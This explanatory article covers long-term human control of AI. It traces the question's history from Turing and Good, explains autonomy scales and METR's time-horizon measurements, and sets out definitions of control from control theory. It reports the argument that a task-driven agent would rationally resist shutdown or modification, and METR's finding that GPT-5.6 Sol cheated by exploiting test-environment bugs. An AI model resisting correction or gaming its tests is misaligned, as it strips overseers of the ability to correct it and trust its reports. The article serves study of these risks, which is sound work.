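# Long-Term Control of Superhuman AI: Autonomy, Predictability, Forecasting and the Research Agenda

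## Where the question of long-term control comes from

Long-term control of artificial intelligence (AI) is the problem of whether people can keep steering AI systems that act on their own as well as humans do, or better. Control here means being able to set a system's goals, see what it does, and reliably change or stop it. Nobody doubts that people can control most machines. A crane operator, for example, understands the job, watches the load and can let go of the lever. It is less clear how an operator could control a system that does the job better than any human operator, works too fast to follow and doesn't wait for instructions. Superhuman AI outperforms the best humans in a particular domain, as chess programs have done for decades. Superintelligence would do so in nearly all domains.

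Researchers worry about loss of control, a state in which people can no longer reliably steer or stop a system and would find it hard or impossible to regain that ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts, draws on evidence up to December 2025. It concludes that AI systems at that time lacked the capabilities to pose this risk but were improving in relevant areas, such as operating without human direction.

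### What an agent is, and how developers train one

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out in pursuit of a goal. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is barely an agent. Developers turn the same model into one by adding scaffolding, which is software that connects it to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the model plans a step, uses a tool, reads the result and plans again, perhaps hundreds of times before a person looks at the work. Its autonomy includes both how far it can act without human direction and how far people allow it to. Both matter for control, because a person who sees only the end result has little chance to step in before a mistake does harm.

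Agents raise questions partly because their developers did not write down what they do. In conventional software, a programmer writes instructions that other programmers can read. Modern AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple computing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers show the network examples, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error whenever the output is wrong. The first stage, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" that has absorbed a great deal of general information.

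Developers then adapt the base model for use through post-training. They may train it further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards wanted outputs and penalises unwanted ones. The reward is sometimes based on human preferences. For mathematics and computer code, it can be based on an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

Developers choose the data, the rewards and the tests, but the model's behaviour comes from weights that are adjusted during training. No line of code specifies what the model will do in a new situation, and researchers still understand the inner workings of these models poorly. Developers find out what a model has learned largely by testing it, so they are in a weaker position than most engineers to predict and control what they build.

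### The question before 2015

The worry that machines might take control from people is much older than AI. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog, 2012), begins with the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 that people were creating their own successors and should destroy every machine. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing expected that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage "take control". In a passage that Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing wrote that even if people managed to stay in control, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, they should feel greatly humbled as a species.

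In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument does not establish how large each improvement would be, so a series of ever smaller improvements would also satisfy its premises. Good thought human survival depended on building such a machine early. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The control problem lies in that condition, because people would be learning how to control the machine from the machine itself.

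Good returned to the question in 1970. In a passage reproduced by lukeprog, he argued that being ready to switch the machine off would not be enough, because a machine whose advice people followed could influence who controlled the switch. He concluded that people should watch the machine's "motivation", as they do with politicians. In 1965 he had also guessed that the first such machine would use vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess what principles its successors would devise. The guess about circuitry has held up well, but no ultraintelligent machine arrived in the twentieth century, although he had thought it more likely than not that one would.

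In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that Good had missed the most disturbing part, which is that such a machine would be no more a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He described what would follow as a runaway "beyond any hope of control". The rabbit comparison is weakened by the fact that rabbits had no hand in designing people. Vinge partly conceded this when he wrote that humans are the initiators and have some freedom to set the initial conditions.

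Vinge's argument from competition has lasted better. He thought that built-in behavioural rules strict enough to make a superhuman system safe would also make it clearly less able than a version without them, so competition between people would favour the more dangerous version. He also thought a legal ban would fail, because automation offers such a large economic and military advantage that a ban would only let someone else build the system first. Both steps assume that safety greatly reduces capability, which is an empirical question. If the reduction is small, or if competitors can agree to accept it together, the conclusion does not follow. Vinge also took seriously the chance that superhuman AI would never arrive. If a minority estimate of the time was right, and computers were as much as ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain, he expected hardware progress to level off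 before they caught up.

Most AI researchers were unmoved for another fifteen years. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term effects of their field. The AAAI asked the panel to consider, among other things, the prospect that machines would reach "human-level" abilities or surpass human intelligence. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), limited the comparison because the biologists had met during a moratorium in a fast-moving science, whereas AI researchers openly found the pace of their own field somewhat disappointing.

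The panel was sceptical of an intelligence explosion, a coming "singularity" and large-scale loss of control, and suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. Its members also agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex computational systems would be valuable for minimising unexpected outcomes, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". These positions are compatible, because a researcher can think a disaster improbable and still want to know what a complicated program might do. Horvitz and Selman reported the panel's conclusions but not its reasoning, which makes the scepticism hard to assess, although the slow pace of progress seems to have been much of the reason.

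Bart Selman, the panel's co-chair, later recalled in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that the panel had seen a need for careful study but "no high urgency" for action, and had found warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Five years on, he reported that sentiment had changed among a good fraction of AI researchers, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work.

Horvitz wanted a longer view than one panel could provide, and in 2014 Stanford University agreed to host a study that would report every five years for a century. The founding memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), lists "Loss of control of AI systems" as a separate topic, alongside privacy, law, warfare and a dozen others. Horvitz asked whether loss of control was possible, how it might happen, and what research would help. He acknowledged that studies might show the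 feared outcomes to be infeasible. He also expected the harm from delays in deploying useful AI, in hospitals for example, to continue to outweigh the concerns. Under "Safety and autonomy", he asked whether a system could recognise that it does not know enough to act and turn to people for help, a question that developers of agents still face.

### The research priorities of 2015

By 2015 the question was on the field's agenda but had not been clearly divided into problems that someone could work on. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) made that division in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. They drafted the document with input from a conference held that year, and it became the basis of an open letter that collected over 8,000 signatures. They argued that few researchers would confidently call the probability of human-level AI negligible, though they did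 not claim it was near. They recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. A modest investment in research then makes sense for the same reason as home insurance, which is worth buying even if the house will probably never burn. This argument supports only a modest investment, and it does not settle how much to spend or whether to slow the development of AI.

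The core of the document divides the ways an AI system can fail to do what people want into four areas of research. It gives an informal question for three of them. The question for the fourth, security, comes from a longer companion text, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*.

| Area | Question | What researchers would work on |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | "Did I build the system right?" | Proving that a system has certain formal properties |
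| Validity | "Did I build the right system?" | Making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements does nothing unwanted |
| Security | "How can I prevent unauthorized access?" | Stopping deliberate manipulation |
| Control | "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" | Keeping meaningful human control once the system is running |

The form of a verification theorem shows how verification differs from validity. Such a theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even with a correct proof, the system can be harmful if φ is false in the real world or ψ specifies the wrong behaviour. Russell and colleagues illustrate a wrong ψ with a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will repeatedly dump and clean up the same dirt. The requirement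 should have been about how clean the floor is. No proof can catch this kind of error, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against.

The document discusses all four areas for both the short term and the long term, and the problems differ between the two. For verification, the long-term difficulty is a system that modifies itself. Such a system would need a way to establish that its successor is sound, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem is an obstacle to the obvious method, which is proving the soundness of one formal system within another of similar strength. For validity, the difficulty is that people cannot write out their preferences for every domain in which a general system might act. Even a complete body of law would not be enough, because its drafters assume that readers will apply it flexibly and already share its background values. For security, defenders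 would have to treat the system itself as a possible threat, as well as outsiders.

The change is greatest for control. In the short term, Russell and colleagues had vehicles and weapons in mind. A car drives itself until it meets a situation it cannot handle, and then a person has to take over. Engineers must decide when the handover should happen, how to carry it out, and which decisions deserve scarce human attention. Handovers between automation and people can go badly wrong, and Horvitz's memo cites China Airlines flight 006 as a troubling case. But the difficulty lies in timing, interface design and the person's grasp of the situation, and nothing in the car's objective favours keeping control.

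In the long term, an AI system might resist human control. If a system selects whichever actions best complete its task, it has reason to avoid anything that would stop it from continuing. Later writers call this avoidance an instrumental subgoal, meaning one that is useful for almost any goal. If people wanted to repurpose the system, switch it off or alter how it makes decisions, the paper argued that it "would rationally avoid these changes". A system without this tendency is called corrigible, and according to the paper, both theoretical and practical work on building one looked tractable. The companion survey gives corrigibility its own heading under long-term control, alongside the choice between safe and unsafe designs for agents.

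The argument applies only if a system picks the best actions for a fixed task, and a network that has learned its behaviour from examples may or may not do this. The three attributed the argument to others and asked for experiments on simple systems to find out when the behaviour appears.

The 2015 document quotes the AAAI panel less carefully. It includes the panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion and its support for further research, but uses an ellipsis to omit the panel's scepticism about large-scale loss of control. That outcome is the subject of the document's section on long-term control.

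### AI capability in late 2026

The question has become practical because AI systems now help to build AI systems, the step on which Good's argument depended. In November 2026 the evaluation nonprofit METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, a leading developer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Outsiders cannot check this closely, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and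 development. Less than a year before, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had listed independent multi-day projects among the things that most experts agreed AI could not do. Progress is uneven and becoming harder to follow, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) stress in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November. According to Newsroom America's account of that update, gains on checkable tasks remain exponential, but models' judgment lags behind. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, although newer models were "borderline above the bar" on such work and those of a year earlier had been clearly below it. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard it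 expects of an employee, including the two that lead its general index of capability.

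## What autonomy is and how it is measured

A test of skill alone can miss autonomy, the ability to get on with a job without much direction. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the overlap of intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks), generality (breadth and adaptability) and autonomy (independence of action), each at or above the level of the most capable humans. He finds the common definition, "human-level AI", unhelpful because it leaves open which humans and which abilities, and because AI already exceeds people at some tasks. He thinks the overlap of all three properties would let AI replace people wholesale, while a system that lacks one of them can be very powerful and still remain a tool.

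### Ability and authority

"Independence of action" covers both the ability to act unaided and the authority to act without asking anyone. Ability comes mostly from training and scaffolding, while authority comes from permissions that an operator can change in minutes, such as passwords, a spending limit or a rule that a person must approve each step.

A thermostat is autonomous within its one small job. It can run for years without help, and its owner lets it switch the heating on and off without asking. It has no generality and hardly any intelligence, so a system can be autonomous without being intelligent. A chess engine plays far better than any human, but it has little authority when a player uses it only to suggest moves. If someone connects the same engine to a website where it accepts challenges and plays whole games, its authority grows but its skill stays the same.

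A chatbot that answers one question is general and fairly intelligent, but it has almost no authority, because a person decides what to do with the answer. Its ability to act unaided is harder to judge, because the underlying model may be able to work for hours once someone gives it tools. An agent running a week-long project needs a lot of this ability, since it has to break a loose goal into steps, notice when a step has failed and recover, with nobody there to catch its errors. Its operator still decides how much authority it has. One company might let it draft changes for a person to approve, while another gives it a credit card and permission to publish. The agent would get the same score on a test of ability in both cases, but it could do more damage in the second before anyone noticed.

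### Scales of autonomy

Engineers graded autonomy long before AI agents existed. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) developed in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before it acts. At level 7 it acts first and then informs the person, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. The 2000 paper applies the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, so a hospital system could rate high for analysing scans and low for ordering treatment.

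This scale mostly measures authority. It doesn't account for the difficulty of the task, so a thermostat, which acts without being asked and shows its setting to anyone who looks, rates about 8.

Two recent scales deal with modern AI. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, list six levels of autonomy: no AI, then AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. They grade performance separately and point out that better performance makes higher levels of autonomy possible but not obligatory. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They treat autonomy as a design decision that a developer can make separately from capability.

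None of these scales has a level marked "human". The last column of the table takes an experienced employee as the yardstick.

| Scale | What it grades | Highest level | "Human-level autonomy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues | How far the computer decides and acts before consulting a person | 10: the computer ignores the person | About 7 for routine work, 5 for large decisions |
| Morris and colleagues | How much of the work the AI leads | 5: the AI is fully autonomous | About 4: the AI leads and a person gives guidance |
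| Feng and colleagues | Which role the user keeps | 5: the user watches and can stop the agent | About 4: the agent works alone and asks for approval at important points |

Employees are below the top of all three scales, because managers, contracts and the law limit what even senior staff may do alone. If "human-level autonomy" refers to authority, it is therefore fairly modest, and an operator could grant it to an incompetent agent as easily as to a competent one. Forecasts and warnings about autonomous AI usually concern ability, which these scales don't measure.

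### How the time horizon works

The best-known measure of that ability is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has a clear goal and a program that scores the result. Time Horizon 1.1, the version METR released in January 2026, has 228 tasks that take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful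 attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), there are typically about four attempts per task, but for 29% of the tasks METR had no usable human times and used a value from an expert instead.

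The agent then tries each task several times, usually six to eight, and either passes or fails each time. METR compares its success rate with the logarithm of the human time, so that going from one minute to two counts as the same step as going from one hour to two. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results. In a technical note of March 2026, METR gives a formula for the curve that simplifies to:

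p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. METR fits h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, where p is 0.8, is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, which are close to METR's results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a one-hour task has t/h = 1/12. Since (1/12)^0.6 is about 0.23, p is 1/1.23, or roughly 82%. The same formula gives 66% for a four-hour task, 50% for a 12-hour task and 40% for a 24-hour task. The 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours, a tenth of the 50% horizon, so the agent's horizon depends heavily on how reliable it has to be.

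A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and an agent's chances vary from task to task. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that included its estimate of GPT-5's horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A long task also has to be a connected piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many workers could share them out. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

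### Measured growth

Horizons have grown very quickly. The first four rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*. The Opus 4.6 figures come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the last row is METR's May 2026 estimate for an early version of the model.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
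| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 16 hours or more | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The horizon doubled about eight times in the three years from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview. METR found a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024, so growth seems to have sped up. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. When Opus 4.6 reached half of that within weeks, she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

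The levels in the table are less certain than the upward trend. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to about a fifth, and the January figures predate that correction. Changing the tasks affects the estimates even more. When METR moved from its original 170 tasks to the current 228, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131 even though the models themselves had not improved, partly because METR estimated horizons for a somewhat different set of models.

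### Where the measurement breaks down

By 2026 the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the leading models. Time Horizon 1.1 contains only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for five of them. No task is longer than 30 hours. If an agent passes most of the long tasks, the data provide little evidence of where its success rate would fall to one half, so the curve has to be extended past the data. METR therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, including its own estimate for Mythos Preview.

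With so few hard tasks, small choices in the analysis have large effects. METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than its real performance, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A steep logistic curve assigns almost no probability to failure on very easy tasks. Models do sometimes fail them, so the fitting procedure flattens the curve, which then reaches 50% at a longer task length. In another test, METR left out the publicly available tasks, and the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

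Measurements of how long tasks take humans are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. Because of this noise, the tasks rated longest are likely to be overestimated, which inflates the time horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, but METR says the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

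Correcting for failed human attempts has the opposite effect and lengthens the estimated horizons. METR averages only successful attempts, which can make hard tasks look shorter than they are because people who give up are left out. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for failed attempts and finds horizons 28 to 47% longer. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of that analysis, because an error that affects all models about equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope. The estimated growth rate is therefore more robust than any single horizon. It could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

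Equal increases in time horizon may also not reflect equal gains in ability. The logistic curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the results of 26 models by fitting a curve that could take any shape, provided that longer tasks never counted as easier. Their curve is close to straight for most task lengths but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. A model that goes from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one has therefore improved much less than a model that goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their version predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did. They don't dispute that horizons, measured in human minutes, have grown exponentially.

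METR has since added much longer tasks. According to its November 2026 update, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information). These horizons come from a different set of tasks, so they aren't exactly comparable with those in the table above.

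Longer tasks don't solve the problem of how to score cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, and it normally counts such runs as failures. It detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same scaffold. When METR counted those runs as failures, the model's 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted them as successes, the horizon was more than 270 hours. When it excluded them, the horizon was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data.

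Counting a cheating run as a failure can understate the model's capability, because the model might have been able to solve the task properly, and counting it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The cheating is also evidence about how models behave, but it means that nobody can say within a factor of 20 how long a task the model could handle.

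### What the time horizon leaves out

METR's tasks are more self-contained than most work and have clearer goals, so an agent never has to find out what a client wants or negotiate with a colleague. The human times come from people who, like a new hire or a freelancer, don't know the project. An employee who has worked on the same code for years might need far less time, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do a day of that employee's work. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of with an automatic test. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, one of the judgment tasks in the November update.

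The gap between benchmark horizons and those for real work may be very large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Naam's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI. The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Naam discusses. The benchmark horizons are estimates based on Epoch AI's index, not METR's measurements. Some real requests may also be impossible to fulfil, and if more than a fifth were impossible at every length, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. Still, such problems alone are unlikely to explain a 33-fold gap, which is consistent with METR's finding that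 messiness hurts performance.

A time horizon measured on software tasks is also a weak guide to horizons in other fields. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. In Aguirre's terms, the measure combines intelligence with the ability to act unaided, but covers little of generality.

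A time horizon doesn't measure how much authority an agent has. A developer can confine a model with a week-long horizon to a chat window, or connect one with a five-minute horizon to a bank account. Anyone deciding how much authority to grant an agent would also want to know its horizon at far higher reliability than 80%. In the worked example, the formula puts the 99% horizon at about 20 seconds, but the curve fits easy tasks too poorly for that figure to mean much. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects them to grow at a similar rate to horizons at lower reliability. The harm from the remaining failures depends on what the agent has permission to access and whether a person can undo its mistakes.

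## What it means to control an AI system, and to lose control

Most definitions of control build on a person's ability to notice an agent's mistakes and undo them. They disagree about what else control requires, and even about what people are supposed to control. The disagreement matters because the EU AI Act and several other regulatory texts call for "human oversight" of AI. Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn that such requirements may turn vague or inconsistent ideas of oversight and control into rules. A company might then comply by paying someone to watch a screen, even if that person couldn't change anything.

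### Definitions of control

Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) lists five requirements for "meaningful human control". People must be able to understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Having one of these abilities doesn't guarantee the others. For example, a bank could cap the size of an agent's payments and still be unable to cancel one below the cap. Aguirre thinks people could not meet all five requirements with a superintelligence, but the list is just as useful for simpler systems.

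*Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability* (Li, Feng and Sun, 2026) defines controllability as a property of a running system. People must be able to interrupt, override, redirect and constrain the system reliably with explicit signals, and it must remain useful when nobody sends one. The last condition rules out a system that is easy to control only because it does nothing. The definition covers everything on Aguirre's list except comprehensibility, although Li and colleagues also want people to be able to audit decisions about control.

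*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) distinguishes four types of control by how a system treats commands. Its example is a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder of the road. Under intention-based control, which Yampolskiy calls "aligned control", it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at the gym without waiting for a command, because it believes that the passenger would benefit from a workout. Yampolskiy accepts that in this last case the AI, not the human, is in control.

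*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in these types. Literal obedience can be dangerous, but people have less control over a system with more freedom to interpret their requests. The trade-off is less severe if people can correct the system's interpretation. If an intention-based car heads for a rest stop, the passenger can say "No, here", and the car can still pull over. Yampolskiy's types describe how a system interprets a command, but not whether a correction will work.

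*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control in terms of people's goals rather than the machine. A person, a company or humanity as a whole is in control if it can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The outcome must not be inevitable, so nobody controls the sunrise. Someone who hopes to win the lottery without cheating isn't in control either, because nobody can do that reliably.

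They derive four requirements from this definition:

- People must be able to set goals, and to replace them when they fail or stop being desirable.
- They need a control loop, in which they or their tools repeatedly sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene.
- Their means of acting must be varied and powerful enough to deal with whatever the environment does. This is called requisite variety.
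- The goals of subordinates and subsystems must be compatible enough with their own.

A delivery company can meet these requirements without directly steering its trucks. It chooses the destinations, tracks the deliveries, finds another route or means of transport when a road closes, and uses bonuses to encourage drivers to arrive on time. Similarly, people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling every AI system. The definition's weakness is that whoever sets the goals also decides what counts as "plausible" and "reliable", so people could stay in control simply by wanting less. Chin and colleagues count replacing productive goals with unproductive ones as a way to lose control, but their definition gives no standard for telling which goals are productive.

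### Controllability and observability

Engineers have two concepts that are more exact, controllability and observability, which Rudolf Kalman introduced around 1960. Engineers describe a system by its state, a list of numbers that changes over time. The system is controllable if, for any two states, some sequence of inputs can take it from one to the other in a finite time. It is observable if someone who knows the inputs can work out the state from the measurements.

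Consider a greenhouse with a heating and cooling unit and an aphid problem. Let x₁ be the number of degrees by which the temperature differs from normal, x₂ the number of aphids, and u the change in temperature that the operator makes each day:

x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = 1.1 × x₂(t)

The aphids increase by 10% a day whatever the temperature, so 100 aphids become 110 and then 121. The operator can choose any temperature, but no input affects the aphid count, x₂, so the system isn't controllable. It is still fully observable if the operator has a thermometer and an accurate aphid counter.

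Now suppose that temperature affects the aphids, and that each degree of cooling removes five of them a day:

x₂(t+1) = 1.1 × x₂(t) + 5 × x₁(t)

The operator can now affect the number of aphids by changing the temperature. Suppose the temperature is normal and there are 100 aphids. The operator lowers the temperature by 24.2 degrees and raises it again a day later. The number of aphids goes to 110 and then to 121 − 5 × 24.2 = 0. The system is controllable, but it isn't observable with only a thermometer, because the aphids have no effect on the temperature. The operator can't tell 100 aphids from 200, and so doesn't know whether to lower the temperature by 24.2 degrees or by 48.4.

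Kalman's test gives the same answers and applies to any linear system x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), where A and B are matrices. A system with n variables is controllable exactly when the columns of B, AB and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B include n linearly independent ones. The first greenhouse fails the test because its columns, (1, 0) and (1, 0), are identical, while the second passes because (1, 0) and (1, 5) are independent.

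The engineer's definition differs from everyday control in several ways. The test ignores side effects and any limit on the size of the input, so it allows a 24-degree drop even though that might kill the tomatoes too. A system can also fail the test harmlessly. If the aphids died off by themselves, the operator would not need to affect them, and engineers would call the system stabilisable. The test also requires equations. Engineers have good ones for a crane, but nobody has a short list of variables that captures what an agent built on a neural network will do next. Researchers have, however, begun to apply control theory to generative models. The two concepts still help separate two problems that an agent's operator could face. The operator could see a failure but be unable to correct it, or have a working control but not know when to use it.

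### Ashby's law of requisite variety

In 1956 W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, published a law about how many responses a controller needs. He used "variety" to mean the number of different states something can take. In his model, the controller, or regulator, chooses a response to a disturbance, and the disturbance and response together determine the outcome. In the table below, the regulator faces eight possible disturbances and has two possible responses. The letters stand for outcomes.

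| Disturbance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
| Response B | e | f | g | h | a | b | c | d |

The regulator does best by choosing A for disturbances 1 to 4 and B for disturbances 5 to 8, which limits the outcomes to a, b, c and d. No strategy can leave fewer than four, because a regulator with only two responses to eight disturbances must give the same response to at least four of them, and the outcomes in each row of the table are all different. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. To get the same outcome every time, the regulator would need eight responses.

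This calculation assumes that a single response never gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. The assumption fails for a greenhouse with thick walls, where many kinds of weather produce the same indoor temperature without any response. A regulator also needs fewer responses if people accept a range of outcomes. For example, two responses are enough if a, b, c and d are all acceptable. A regulator can reach the minimum only if it recognises each disturbance in time and knows the right response.

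A working off switch also violates the assumption, because it gives the same outcome whatever the system was doing. Ashby's law therefore doesn't prove that people with a few options cannot stop a system with millions. The law is more relevant to keeping a system running and on course, where the right correction depends on what has gone wrong.

Control also depends on how quickly the controller responds. Chin and colleagues point out that a heating system powerful enough for a blizzard will still fail if it measures the temperature once a year. A person who reviews a fast agent's work once a day could have a similar problem. Chin and colleagues also describe a tension between variety, the range of situations a system can handle, and the compatibility of goals. Strict rules keep a subordinate in line but reduce its variety, so an operator who gives an agent more authority may gain flexibility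 but lose some assurance about how the agent will use that authority.

### Alignment, containment and influence

Control differs from alignment, which is the match between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend. According to Uuk and colleagues, a system's robust pursuit of what its developers intend is sufficient for control but not necessary, because safety measures might keep even a misaligned system under control. Li and colleagues argue that alignment doesn't guarantee control, since a system can behave well on the whole and still carry on after an order to stop.

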